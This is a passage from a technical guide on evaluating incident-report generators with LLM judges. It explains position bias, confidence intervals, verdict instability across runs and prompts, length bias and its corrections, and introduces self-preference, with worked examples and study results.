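Random variation favours each generator in some verdicts, so it averages out as comparisons accumulate. Position bias, however, is systematic. If generator X's report always comes first and the judge model tends to favour the first report, the results are skewed towards X, and running a thousand comparisons instead of a hundred does not reduce the distortion. Repeating the evaluation with the reports in the same order would give almost the same win rate, which could easily be mistaken for proof that the result is sound.

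The experiments below used chat questions, programming and mathematics tasks, answers drawn from document collections, and summaries. None used incident reports. They show how judge models can behave, but a developer would have to repeat them on incident reports to get figures that apply to such reports.

### The same incidents in both orders

Suppose a judge model compares reports by generators X and Y on 100 incidents. It judges each pair in both orders and must pick a winner each time.

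| Result over the two orders | Incidents |
|---|---|
| X wins both times | 48 |
| Y wins both times | 27 |
| Whichever report comes first wins | 25 |

If the developer had always put X first, X would have won 73% of the 100 comparisons (48 + 25). If X had always been second, it would have won 48%. X would appear to win clearly in the first case and lose narrowly in the second, although the reports and the judge are the same. Judging each pair in both orders and counting the 25 inconsistent pairs as ties gives X a win rate of (48 + 12.5) ÷ 100, or 60.5%.

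In the same counts, the report shown first won 125 of the 200 judgements, or 62.5%, so the position bias is 12.5 percentage points above an even split. The gap between X's two win rates is 25 points, twice the bias. The gap is always twice the bias when there are no ties, so a reader can use a published bias figure to work out how much a fixed order would distort the result.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, separate quality from position with a pair of equations. They use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In simplified notation:

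log-odds of X winning when first = quality + position

log-odds of X winning when second = quality − position

A single order gives one equation with two unknowns, quality and position, so we can't tell how much of X's 73% win rate is due to quality. With both orders, the average of the two log-odds gives the quality term and half their difference gives the position term. Zhang and colleagues fit their model to individual pairs, but the overall rates give a rough illustration. X wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. These rates correspond to log-odds of 0.99 and −0.08, so the quality term is about 0.46 and the position term about 0.54. On these figures, coming first helps a report slightly more than coming from the better generator. The quality term alone implies a win rate of 61%, close to the 60.5% average of the two rates.

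### The margin of error

The 60.5% still depends on which 100 incidents the developer tested. An approximate 95% interval takes four steps:

1. Score each incident 1 if X wins both times, 0.5 if the verdict follows the order, and 0 if Y wins both times. The mean score is 0.605.
2. Find the variance, which is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean: (48 × 1 + 25 × 0.25) ÷ 100 − 0.605² = 0.1765.
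3. Divide by the number of incidents and take the square root to get the standard error: √(0.1765 ÷ 100) = 0.042.
4. Multiply by 1.96, which gives a margin of 0.082, or 8.2 percentage points.

The interval runs from 52% to 69%. It excludes 50%, so X's lead is probably not due only to a lucky choice of incidents, at least for this judge model and this prompt.

For the evaluation in which X always came first, the same method gives an interval of 64% to 82%, which doesn't contain 60.5%. A margin of error describes chance variation in the sample and doesn't account for a bias that affects the whole sample.

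#### Why a second judgement is not a second incident

Treating the 200 verdicts from the order swap as separate comparisons would understate the margin of error, at 6.8 points. Ten runs in each order would produce 2,000 verdicts and an apparent margin of 2.1 points, even if the extra runs only repeated the original verdicts.

This precision is false because judging the same incident again gives no information about incidents outside the sample. If X is good at database failures and the sample happens to contain many of them, every rerun will favour X for the same reason. Extra judgements can remove the variation from judging, but not the variation between incidents.

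| Design | Judgements | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 incidents, one judgement each, random order | 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 100 incidents, both orders | 200 | ±8.2 points |
| 200 incidents, one judgement each, random order | 200 | ±6.8 points |
| 200 incidents, both orders | 400 | ±5.8 points |

For the same number of judgements, adding new incidents narrows the margin of error more than repeating comparisons with the order swapped. But new incidents with good records are often hard to find, and a second judgement costs very little. Swapping the order also shows the developer which verdicts depended on it.

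When each incident has several verdicts, a bootstrap gives a correct interval without a special formula. A program draws 100 incidents at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and includes all the verdicts on each incident drawn. It calculates the win rate, repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) repeats this procedure 20,000 times on a set of test questions, keeping all the runs of each question together.

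### A system that beats itself

A simple way to test an evaluation is to run it on a comparison that should end in a tie. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, did this with LightRAG, a system that answers questions by retrieving passages from a document collection using a graph of people, things and their relations. They ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and had a judge model compare the two sets of answers. Since the same system wrote both, each set should have won about half the time. But the judge favoured whichever answer came first, and the win rates differed by more than 30 percentage points depending on the order.

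The usual evaluation in that field worsened the problem by keeping each system's answers in a fixed position and allowing no ties. Zeng and colleagues applied this procedure to the two runs of LightRAG with five different judge models, and each of the five rated one run better than the other, even though both came from the same system. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, one run won 90% of the comparisons. Position explains only part of that margin, since the winning answers were also longer. When Zeng and colleagues used their own procedure, which covers both orders, matches the lengths and allows ties, the two runs came out level.

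A developer of incident-report generators can copy this test by having one generator write two reports on every incident. The reports need to be written separately, because identical texts are very easy to recognise as a tie. Soumik (2026, *Judging the Judges*) gave five judge models pairs of identical answers, allowed ties, and found a position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means that the first answer always wins. Soumik calls this bias negligible, but one of the five judges, GPT-4o, was extremely sensitive to order when it had to choose between two different summaries.

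### GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same summaries

That result comes from *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025), which compared two ways of summarising long material in response to a question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant passages and writes from them. GraphRAG first organises the material into a graph. The study tested a local version of GraphRAG, which looks up details about particular people and events, and a global version, which relies on broad overviews. The summaries covered meeting transcripts (QMSum) and stories (ODSum-story). Meeting summaries are fairly similar to incident reports, as both condense a long record for a reader who was not there.

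GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 each chose the more comprehensive summary in both orders, with no ties. The figures show how often GraphRAG won against RAG:

| Version and material | Judge model | GraphRAG first | GraphRAG second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, meetings | GPT-4o | 97% | 12% | 54% |
| Local, meetings | GPT-5.4 | 44% | 12% | 28% |
| Local, stories | GPT-4o | 62% | 26% | 44% |
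| Local, stories | GPT-5.4 | 47% | 23% | 35% |
| Global, meetings | GPT-4o | 59% | 0% | 29% |
| Global, meetings | GPT-5.4 | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Global, stories | GPT-4o | 26% | 6% | 16% |
| Global, stories | GPT-5.4 | 12% | 3% | 8% |

In the first row, the order decides the result almost completely. A researcher who used only one order would have found GraphRAG far better if it always came first and far worse if it always came second. The summary in first place lost only 3% of comparisons in one order and 12% in the other, so at least 85% of the pairs went to whichever summary came first. The average of 54% therefore depends on at most the remaining 15%. It mainly shows that GPT-4o could not separate the two summaries, rather than that it judged them roughly equal in quality.

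GPT-5.4 was much less sensitive to order, and it preferred RAG in every row whichever summary came first. With this judge, GraphRAG's win rate for local summaries of meetings still differed by 32 points between the orders. Even after averaging the two orders, GPT-4o put GraphRAG narrowly ahead for those summaries, while GPT-5.4 put it far behind.

The gap between the orders also shrinks when one summary is clearly better. Both judges found the global version less comprehensive than RAG. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gap for meetings was 32 points for the local version and 6 for the global one.

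### How large position bias is in other models

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements. The researchers tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, the chat questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced, and presented each pair of answers in both orders. Their bias figure is the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. The right-hand column doubles this figure to give the gap there would be between a generator's win rate if it always came first and its win rate if it always came second, assuming no ties.

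| Judge model | Position bias | Implied gap between the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 16.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 18.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 25.0 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 38.4 points |

The judge in the worked example has the same bias as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Small and cheap models tend to do worse, but stronger models are not always less biased. In this test, GPT-5.4 has a larger bias than the much older GPT-4o (0.045). The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models may behave differently in normal use. Newer versions of most of these models have come out since the tests in March and April 2026.

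A low score on one kind of text does not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on the chat questions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs of summaries, where its choice often changed with the order. In 794 pairs it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one pair did it choose whichever came first. From all the verdicts on these summaries, they estimated a position term for three judge models. For two equally good summaries, the estimates imply that the second would win this share of the verdicts that were not ties:

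- Claude Haiku 4.5: 99%
- GPT-4o-mini: 76%
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 55%

Even the direction of the bias can change between studies. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary here, but Zeng and colleagues found that the same model favoured the first answer. A developer can use published bias figures to help choose a judge model, but not to correct a win rate for incident reports.

Position bias also depends on how close the two texts are in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the bias is strongest when the difference is small. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a correction method, lists the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison as influences. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the texts, the median judge changed its verdict in 9% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions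 with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. For most judges, order is likely to matter most when developers compare a generator with a slightly revised version of it, which is the comparison they run most often.

### The same prompt, a different verdict

Even with the order fixed, a judge model may not repeat its verdict. Part of the reason is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Verdicts still vary in practice at temperature zero, although the model should then always choose the most likely word and many developers assume its verdicts will be identical. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suggests that this variation comes from small rounding differences that arise when a provider's servers process many users' requests together, but the study did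 not test the cause.

Yorke measured the effect with 500 programming and mathematics tasks. GPT-4.1 compared fixed answers by two other models, in both orders, at temperature zero and with the model version held constant. The overall score was stable across three runs, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the tasks changed between a win, a tie and a loss between each pair of runs. The changes largely cancelled out. Of the 105 tasks that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

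Most of this instability came from close pairs. On a rerun, 43% of outcomes changed for pairs that had tied in a separate run, compared with about 5% for pairs in which one answer had been strongly preferred in that run.

The amount of variation depends heavily on the judge. Ayyagari ran four judge models ten times each on three sets of chat questions, also at temperature zero. On one set, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 0.13% of the time, while two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed 4.9% of the time. On the items where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

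A stable total is good enough for ranking two generators that are clearly different, but it is less reassuring when they are close. After removing the effects of order and length, Zeng and colleagues compared a graph-based system with a simpler one five times on the same questions. Each system won two trials and the fifth was a tie, so a researcher who ran only one trial could have reported any of the three results. Unstable individual verdicts also matter if a developer uses them to list the incidents where a new version did worse. On Yorke's figures, about a fifth of that list could change overnight with no change to the generator.

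### Changing the prompt or the judge

Yorke also tested changes to the instructions. When one version told GPT-4.1 to put factual and technical accuracy first, the overall score moved by only half a point, but 26.9% of the outcomes changed, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain. Two developers who word the accuracy criterion differently could publish nearly the same win rate while disagreeing about which reports won.

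Another version of the prompt asked for the verdict alone, without reasoning, and dropped several other instructions. It lowered the score by 4.1 points and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. On a rerun, 5.6% of outcomes changed, compared with 21.2% for the standard prompt. A developer who chose prompts by repeatability alone would pick this one, although part of its repeatability comes from the additional ties.

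Replacing the judge can change more verdicts than rerunning the same one, even when the total score barely changes. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score moved by 0.2 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between runs of GPT-4.1 and 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. The expected winner came out ahead in every run of the main judge for 12 pairs, but it came out ahead with every judge that assessed the pair for only 8.

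### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Position bias in the overall win rate | Order still decides individual verdicts and adds chance variation |
| Order swap with ties | Position bias in the win rate and in individual verdicts | Mistakes that the judge makes in both orders |
| Repeated runs | Run-to-run variation | Position bias, if the order stays the same |
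| Several judges | The peculiarities of one judge | Errors that the judges share |
| More incidents | Chance in the choice of incidents | Every systematic error |

Randomising the order is the remedy that takes the least computation, because it needs only one judgement per incident. In the worked example it would give 60.5% on average, but it would count each of the 25 order-dependent incidents as a full win for a side chosen, in effect, at random.

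Verdicts that change when the order is swapped are counted as ties, and the evidence suggests that this is the right way to treat them. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judge models on pairs with a reference answer. When the verdict changed with the order, the first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. When the verdict stayed the same, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. Consistent verdicts were therefore more likely to be right, but at least three in ten were still wrong.

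Soumik found that judging each pair in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% on LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better. The swap turned some correct verdicts into ties, which count as errors on that test. A win rate is less vulnerable because ties get half credit, which makes it the average of the win rates in the two orders. The number of ties also depends on the prompt. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 32.8% ties after a swap with a basic prompt, but 12.5% with a prompt that required scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning. Each tie pulls the win rate towards 50%, so a judge that is very sensitive to order can make a real difference between generators look small.

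The judge also needs to be able to call a tie in each judgement. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often two texts are equally good. If a judge that must choose picks X 60% of the time, X may be better in 60% of cases, or most pairs may be equally good and X may be better in most of the rest.

Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs makes unstable verdicts more repeatable, but it takes many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks 50 times each, at the normal temperature and with the answers in random order. On average, 13.6% of the judgements differed from the majority for that task, a figure that combines order effects with run-to-run variation. It took 11 judgements for the majority to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-judgement majority, which may itself be wrong.

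Zeng and colleagues run each prompt twice in each order and repeat the whole evaluation 25 times, which gives 100 judgements per question, and they publish the spread of the 25 win rates. A narrow spread means that another trial on the same 150 questions would probably give a similar result, but it is little guide to how the systems would do on other questions. Similarly, in Ayyagari's analysis of a ranking of ten models, the main judge could not reliably separate four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs, and most of that uncertainty came from the limited set of questions rather than from inconsistency in the judge's verdicts.

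A majority vote among several judges can correct a mistake that only one of them makes. If three judges are each right on 70% of incidents and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 78%. If they all fail on the same incidents, the majority is right on only 70%, and the panel costs three times as much as one judge without being more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as one component of reliability, together with the gain from combining judges.

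Zhang and colleagues argue that the opposing position biases of different judges cancel out in a panel. But all three judges in their data leaned towards the second summary, so a majority vote in a single order would have kept the bias. Each judge in a panel therefore needs to see the summaries in both orders. Judges from a different developer than the generators may share fewer errors with each other, but judges without the logs will probably all accept the same plausible false cause.

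Agreement between runs is the easiest of these properties to measure but also the easiest to misread, because a judge can repeat its verdicts and still be biased or inaccurate. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. It also had the largest position bias of all 21 judges and one of the lowest levels of agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent judge between runs in Ayyagari's tests on chat questions, but the most biased towards the second position in Zhang and colleagues' tests on summaries.

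A judge without position bias can still give repeatable verdicts that are wrong. In the invented incident, a judge model without the logs might choose Report B in both orders, on every run and with every version of the prompt. It would then score perfectly on every reliability test, even though Report B has the wrong cause.

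## Preference for longer reports

Swapping the order of two reports can expose position bias but not length bias. A judge model that favours the longer report will pick it in either order, so its verdict looks consistent.

### Length, content and coverage

Length bias is the effect of length on the verdict when the useful content stays the same. A developer can measure it with pairs of reports that contain the same facts but differ in length:

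length bias = share of pairs the longer report wins − share of pairs the shorter report wins

The result lies between −1 and 1. A result of 0.4, with no ties, means that the longer report wins 70% of the pairs. If a judge prefers a longer report because only that report mentions the lost orders, the judge is correctly crediting coverage and shows no length bias.

In incident reports, a preference for length is hard to distinguish from a preference for content. A judge prompted to choose the more comprehensive report should favor the one with more content, and more content takes more words. But an extra sentence can also repeat an earlier point, add an unnecessary detail, or state something false. In the invented incident, Report B is twice as long as Report A. Some of the extra text gives the number of lost orders, 2,140, and some explains a software update that never happened. A judge without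 the logs may well give Report B credit for both.

A correlation between length and score doesn't show whether a judge favours length itself or longer texts are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after allowing for the question, the judge, the generator and the position. In *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two judge models scored long financial research reports from 0 to 100 against checklists. The estimates imply that a report twice as long scored about 6 points higher with one judge and 4 with the other. *DEER*, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and quality scores across 800 research reports. The longer texts in the first two studies may have been better, and in *DEER* a bias towards length could have offset weaker content in the longer reports.

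*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, uses human readers as the baseline. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. When the human annotators called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Those pairs come close to meeting the definition above, because the annotators saw no difference in quality. People may also prefer long answers for poor reasons, so a judge that agrees with them could share their bias.

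### One extra sentence

Zeng and colleagues measured the preference for longer text by comparing answers that the retrieval system LightRAG had written to the same questions in two separate runs. The answers had similar core content and averaged about 200 tokens. After position bias was removed, a difference of 25 tokens, roughly one sentence, could still put the longer answer's win rate more than 50 percentage points above the shorter one's. Without ties, this means the longer answer wins over 75% of the pairs.

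The longer answers had similar but not identical content, so some may have included an extra fact. Zeng and colleagues also noticed that adding meaningless tokens could improve an answer's chances, which content cannot explain, but they give no figure for this. The experiment also doesn't show whether 25 extra tokens would matter in a 2,400-word report, or whether the report would have to be longer by the same proportion, about 300 words.

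The same study shows how much answer length and order can distort a published ranking. Under the usual evaluation, LightRAG beat a plain baseline, NaiveRAG, by 72% to 28%. NaiveRAG retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the question and uses no graph. LightRAG's answers were usually longer and were always presented first. When Zeng and colleagues controlled for order and length and repeated the trials, NaiveRAG came out slightly ahead.

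We can't attribute that reversal to length alone, because the new procedure also used different questions, scored the answers on a scale, replaced one of the four criteria and allowed ties. Even after the lengths were matched, LightRAG still beat NaiveRAG on comprehensiveness for questions about a collection of music textbooks, though it lost overall. A developer who mainly wants fuller incident reports might reasonably still choose LightRAG.

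### Rewarding filler or rewarding completeness

Soumik used two sets of pairs to find out which judges reward length for its own sake. The first set paired each of 50 short answers (averaging 64 words) with an expansion (averaging 178 words) meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The second set paired each of 25 full answers (averaging 485 words) with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that only counts words prefers the longer text in both sets, while a judge that weighs content prefers it only in the second.

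| Judge model | Length bias on padded pairs, basic prompt | Length bias on padded pairs, detailed prompt | Chose the full answer over the cut one, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges identified a complete answer, but with the basic prompt three of them also favoured filler. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter text, though its −0.12 is a difference of only six verdicts out of 50.

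The detailed prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. This setup moved four of the five judges towards the longer text. It also raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on chat answers by 11.5 percentage points. A developer who chose a prompt for its agreement with people could therefore make length bias worse without noticing.

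In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so the longer text contained no added filler. Soumik ran the tests in 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five judges. The difference between models is still a reason to test each judge for length bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found length bias in three of its four judges and none in the fourth.

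#### Padding and deletion in long reports

Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on 30 of their financial reports. They first deleted every passage that answered one question on the checklist. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions that shared no deleted passage hardly changed, so the drop was due to the missing analysis and not just to the report being shorter.

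They then padded the reports with either 40% more text on an unrelated subject or duplicated paragraphs. The average gain was between 0 and 1.1 points out of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero. But with 30 reports, the test could rule out only gains above about 3 points.

These judges had to cite a passage for every item they credited, a check that is missing when a judge only names the better report. Wang and colleagues also didn't test on-topic filler, the kind an incident report is likely to contain. A general paragraph about the importance of backups doesn't look out of place in an outage report the way a paragraph about an unrelated industry does.

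Length is probably a minor cause of error when a language model compares reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) attributes 7.7% of judges' errors on research reports to structure or length, and 63.5% to judging by features unrelated to the criteria.

#### How much length it takes to hide an error

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) gave a small judge model pairs of answers in which one was objectively worse. They concluded that length began to influence its verdicts once the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. They also wrote 17 pairs with a long wrong answer and showed them in both orders. GPT-3.5 picked the right answer 21% of the time and GPT-4o 91%, so stronger models were already much less susceptible to this bias in 2024.

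The ratio of two is consistent with the 25 tokens in Zeng and colleagues' experiment because the pairs were different. A single extra sentence can decide between two answers of nearly equal quality, but outweighing a visible error takes much more text. A judge without the logs or a good reference finds no clear mistake in Report B to weigh against its extra length.

Park and colleagues also describe a "concreteness bias", a tendency to trust answers with figures, citations and technical terms. Incident reports are full of such details. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found a related problem: models judging answers about images often preferred the more informative answer even when the image showed that it was wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer misled them in about a third of the pairs, but only just above guessing when it misled them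 in half. Giving two reports the same length does not correct this, because a false but detailed cause can take as many words as a true one.

### Correcting for length

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length, as Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt does. But none of the prompts Soumik tested reduced length bias in every judge, so the developer also needs a correction that does not depend on the judge following an instruction.

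#### Matching the lengths

Zeng and colleagues first let both systems answer freely. They then have the system with the shorter answer write a new one, with the longer answer's length as the target. They accept a difference of up to 10 words. If several attempts fail, a language model appends text to the shorter answer without changing its meaning. This works for 85% of pairs, and they discard the rest.

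The new answer can use retrieved material that the first one left out, which makes the comparison fairer. But the judge no longer compares the text that users would get. A system that found little material also has to stretch it, and the final step deliberately adds filler.

A developer can instead leave the reports unchanged and compare only those of similar length. Wang and colleagues compared 1,607 pairs of reports on the same task, with lengths within 20% of each other. The model GLM-5.3 won 60% of its pairs and Claude Opus 5.5 won 52%, although Claude had the highest score over all the reports. The order of the two models in the matched pairs is statistically uncertain. Matching also changes the sample, because a generator that usually writes long reports is represented only by its shorter ones or compared with unusually long reports from other generators.

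#### A word limit for every generator

Setting the same word limit for all generators before they write avoids rewriting or discarding reports afterwards. It also reflects how people use incident reports, since an engineer on call has limited time. Each generator must then select which facts to include, and the comparison tests that selection.

Complaints about short malware summaries in Kramer and colleagues' study suggest that a single length limit rarely suits every incident. The developer could set separate limits for simple and complex incidents, based on reports that experts consider adequate. If a report exceeds its limit, the generator should write it again, because cutting off the end would create an omission that the generator did not make.

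Comparing reports under a word limit shows only which system is better at that length, say 600 words, but the developer may want to know which is better when each writes at its usual length.

#### Regression adjustment

Statistical adjustment leaves the reports unchanged and estimates what the win rate would have been at equal length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the best-known version for a chat benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. For two report generators, X and Y, their formula becomes:

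log-odds of X winning = quality + *b* × tanh(*d* ÷ *s*) + incident

*d* is the length of X's report minus the length of Y's, and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences over all incidents. The coefficient *b* measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Tanh rises quickly, then levels off at 1, so each extra word matters less than the one before. The quality term is X's general advantage, and the incident term accounts for incidents that suit one generator better than the other.

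The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit the formula to the verdicts and the lengths of the reports.
2. Set the length term to zero, as if both reports had been equally long.
3. Convert the remaining log-odds into a probability for each incident and average the results.

Suppose the fit gives a quality term of 0.2 and a length coefficient *b* of 0.6, and the incident term is zero. On an incident where X's report is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46. The log-odds are then 0.2 + 0.46 = 0.66, which gives X a 66% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 and the chance is 55%, so most of X's apparent lead on that incident came with the extra length.

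Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking the same model for concise, normal or detailed answers. Against its own normal answers, a version of GPT-4 had these win rates:

| Instruction to the model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The adjustment also brought the ranking of 38 chat models closer to Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. However, Chatbot Arena's voters were not checking reports against logs.

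A generator can raise its adjusted win rate by writing very short answers where it does badly, because the regression attributes those losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, its raw win rate was 3.7%, but its adjusted rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of *b* lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, which is still far too high. An incident-report generator could benefit in the same way by accident if it writes only a line or two whenever it fails to find the cause.

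The method also needs data from enough models and enough variation in length. AlpacaEval had more than 120 models, so Dubois and colleagues could estimate how difficult each instruction was. A developer with two generators and one verdict per incident can't reliably estimate the corresponding term for incident difficulty and would have to drop it. If one generator's reports are always longer by about the same amount, the regression can't separate quality from length. The developer would then need extra reports, for example concise and detailed versions from each generator.

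### When a correction removes real coverage

All these corrections are open to the same objection, that a report may be longer because it contains more useful information. Suppose a judge ignores length and counts only the needed facts. If X's longer reports contain more of those facts, length will predict winning in the regression. Setting the length term to zero then lowers X's estimated win rate, even though X deserved those wins.

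Kumar's situation reports suggest that this is a real risk. Across 102 generated reports on Cyclone Idai, the correlation between length and completeness was 0.53. However, a judge model scored completeness, so its own length bias may have raised the figure. Even at 0.53, length accounts for only roughly a quarter of the variation in completeness (0.53² ≈ 0.28).

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes overcorrection for length in reward models, which score answers while another model is in training. Two methods weakened the link between length and score but lowered the reward models' overall accuracy. Failures more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A request for a comprehensive incident report is likely to be such a prompt.

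Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants a comparison at equal length. They also point out that the regression can include other features. A developer of incident reports could therefore add a coverage term:

log-odds of X winning = quality + *b* × length difference + *c* × coverage difference

The coverage difference is the gap in comprehensiveness between the two reports, and the developer sets only the length term to zero. X then still gets credit for reporting the lost orders, but not for repeating them. The developer needs a measure of comprehensiveness that doesn't favour long reports.

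Adding the coverage term also takes more data, because length and coverage are correlated. If their differences between paired reports correlate at 0.53, the developer needs about 40% more comparisons to estimate *b* as precisely as without the term, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.53²) is about 1.4.

### A padding test and a deletion test

A developer can test the judge directly by changing reports in known ways. Reports A and B from the invented incident provide four useful pairs:

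| Test | First version | Second version | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Report A | Report A with filler | Tie or the first |
| Deletion | Report B | Report B without the lost orders | The first |
| Replacement | Report B | Report B with filler in place of the lost orders | The first |
| Removing an error | Report B | Report B without the false software update | The second |

The padding test measures length bias by adding filler to a report. The filler should sound natural and stay on topic, for example "Data loss can have serious consequences for any organisation that relies on its databases." It must not add facts about the incident. A person should check this, because a language model asked to elaborate may invent facts. Adding 10%, 50% and 100% to the length shows whether one extra sentence is enough to change the verdict or whether the length must double.

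The deletion test checks whether the judge detects a missing fact, but a judge that always prefers the longer report would also pass. The replacement test therefore keeps the length constant. If the judge prefers the full Report B in the deletion test but calls a tie in the replacement test, it was probably responding to length.

Removing the false update makes the report shorter and more accurate without losing any correct information. A judge without the logs or a reference cannot tell that the update is false and will probably prefer the longer version. If a judge with the logs also prefers the longer version, it either missed the evidence or gave the extra detail too much weight.

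One incident isn't enough to estimate a rate, so the developer should make the same kinds of change to reports on at least 50 incidents, have the judge compare each pair in both orders and allow ties. Comparing Report A with a reworded version of the same length also shows how often the judge picks a winner when neither length nor content has changed. Wang and colleagues needed such a control because one of their judges lowered its scores by an average of 2.5 points when it assessed unchanged reports a second time.

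If experts have already marked the better report in each of a set of ordinary pairs, the developer can also use the measure of length bias from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. This is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer text is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter text is better. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second has a length bias of 25 points. Unlike the padding test, this measure uses real reports, but one group may be harder to judge for reasons other than length.

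A developer can also use the padded reports to measure how much of a win rate depends on length. Suppose generator X writes longer reports than generator Y and wins 62% of comparisons. The developer pads Y's reports to the same length as X's, without adding facts, and repeats the evaluation. If X's win rate falls to 54%, length alone accounted for about 8 points, and the 54% still includes any advantage from X's fuller coverage. If the judge penalises filler, the padding also lowers Y's win rate, and 8 points is an underestimate.

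## Self-preference in judge models

When the judge model or a closely related model wrote one of the reports, the judge may favour that report beyond its merits, a bias called self-preference. Swapping the order of the reports or matching their lengths can't expose this bias, because neither changes which model wrote the favoured report.

Self-preference is most serious when the generators run on different models. If generator X runs on GPT and generator Y on Claude, any bonus that a GPT judge gives its own family goes only to X. If both run on GPT models and differ only in their prompts, both get the bonus and it largely cancels out.

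Most of the evidence comes from chat answers, medical advice, program code and news summaries. One study used generated situation reports, and its results are hard to interpret.

### Four explanations for the same verdict

Suppose Claude wrote Report A on the invented incident, GPT wrote Report B, and a GPT judge picks Report B. There are four possible reasons:

- quality: Report B is better;
- recognition: the judge detects that the text is its own and favours it for that reason;
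- familiarity: the judge favours wording that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it;
- labelling: the prompt or the report names the author, and the judge reacts to the name.

A judge model may prefer its own incident report because that report is better, in which case the preference is justified. Preferences based on other factors, such as the author's name or familiar wording, are biases, and they need different remedies. For example, removing the author's name doesn't correct a preference for familiar wording.

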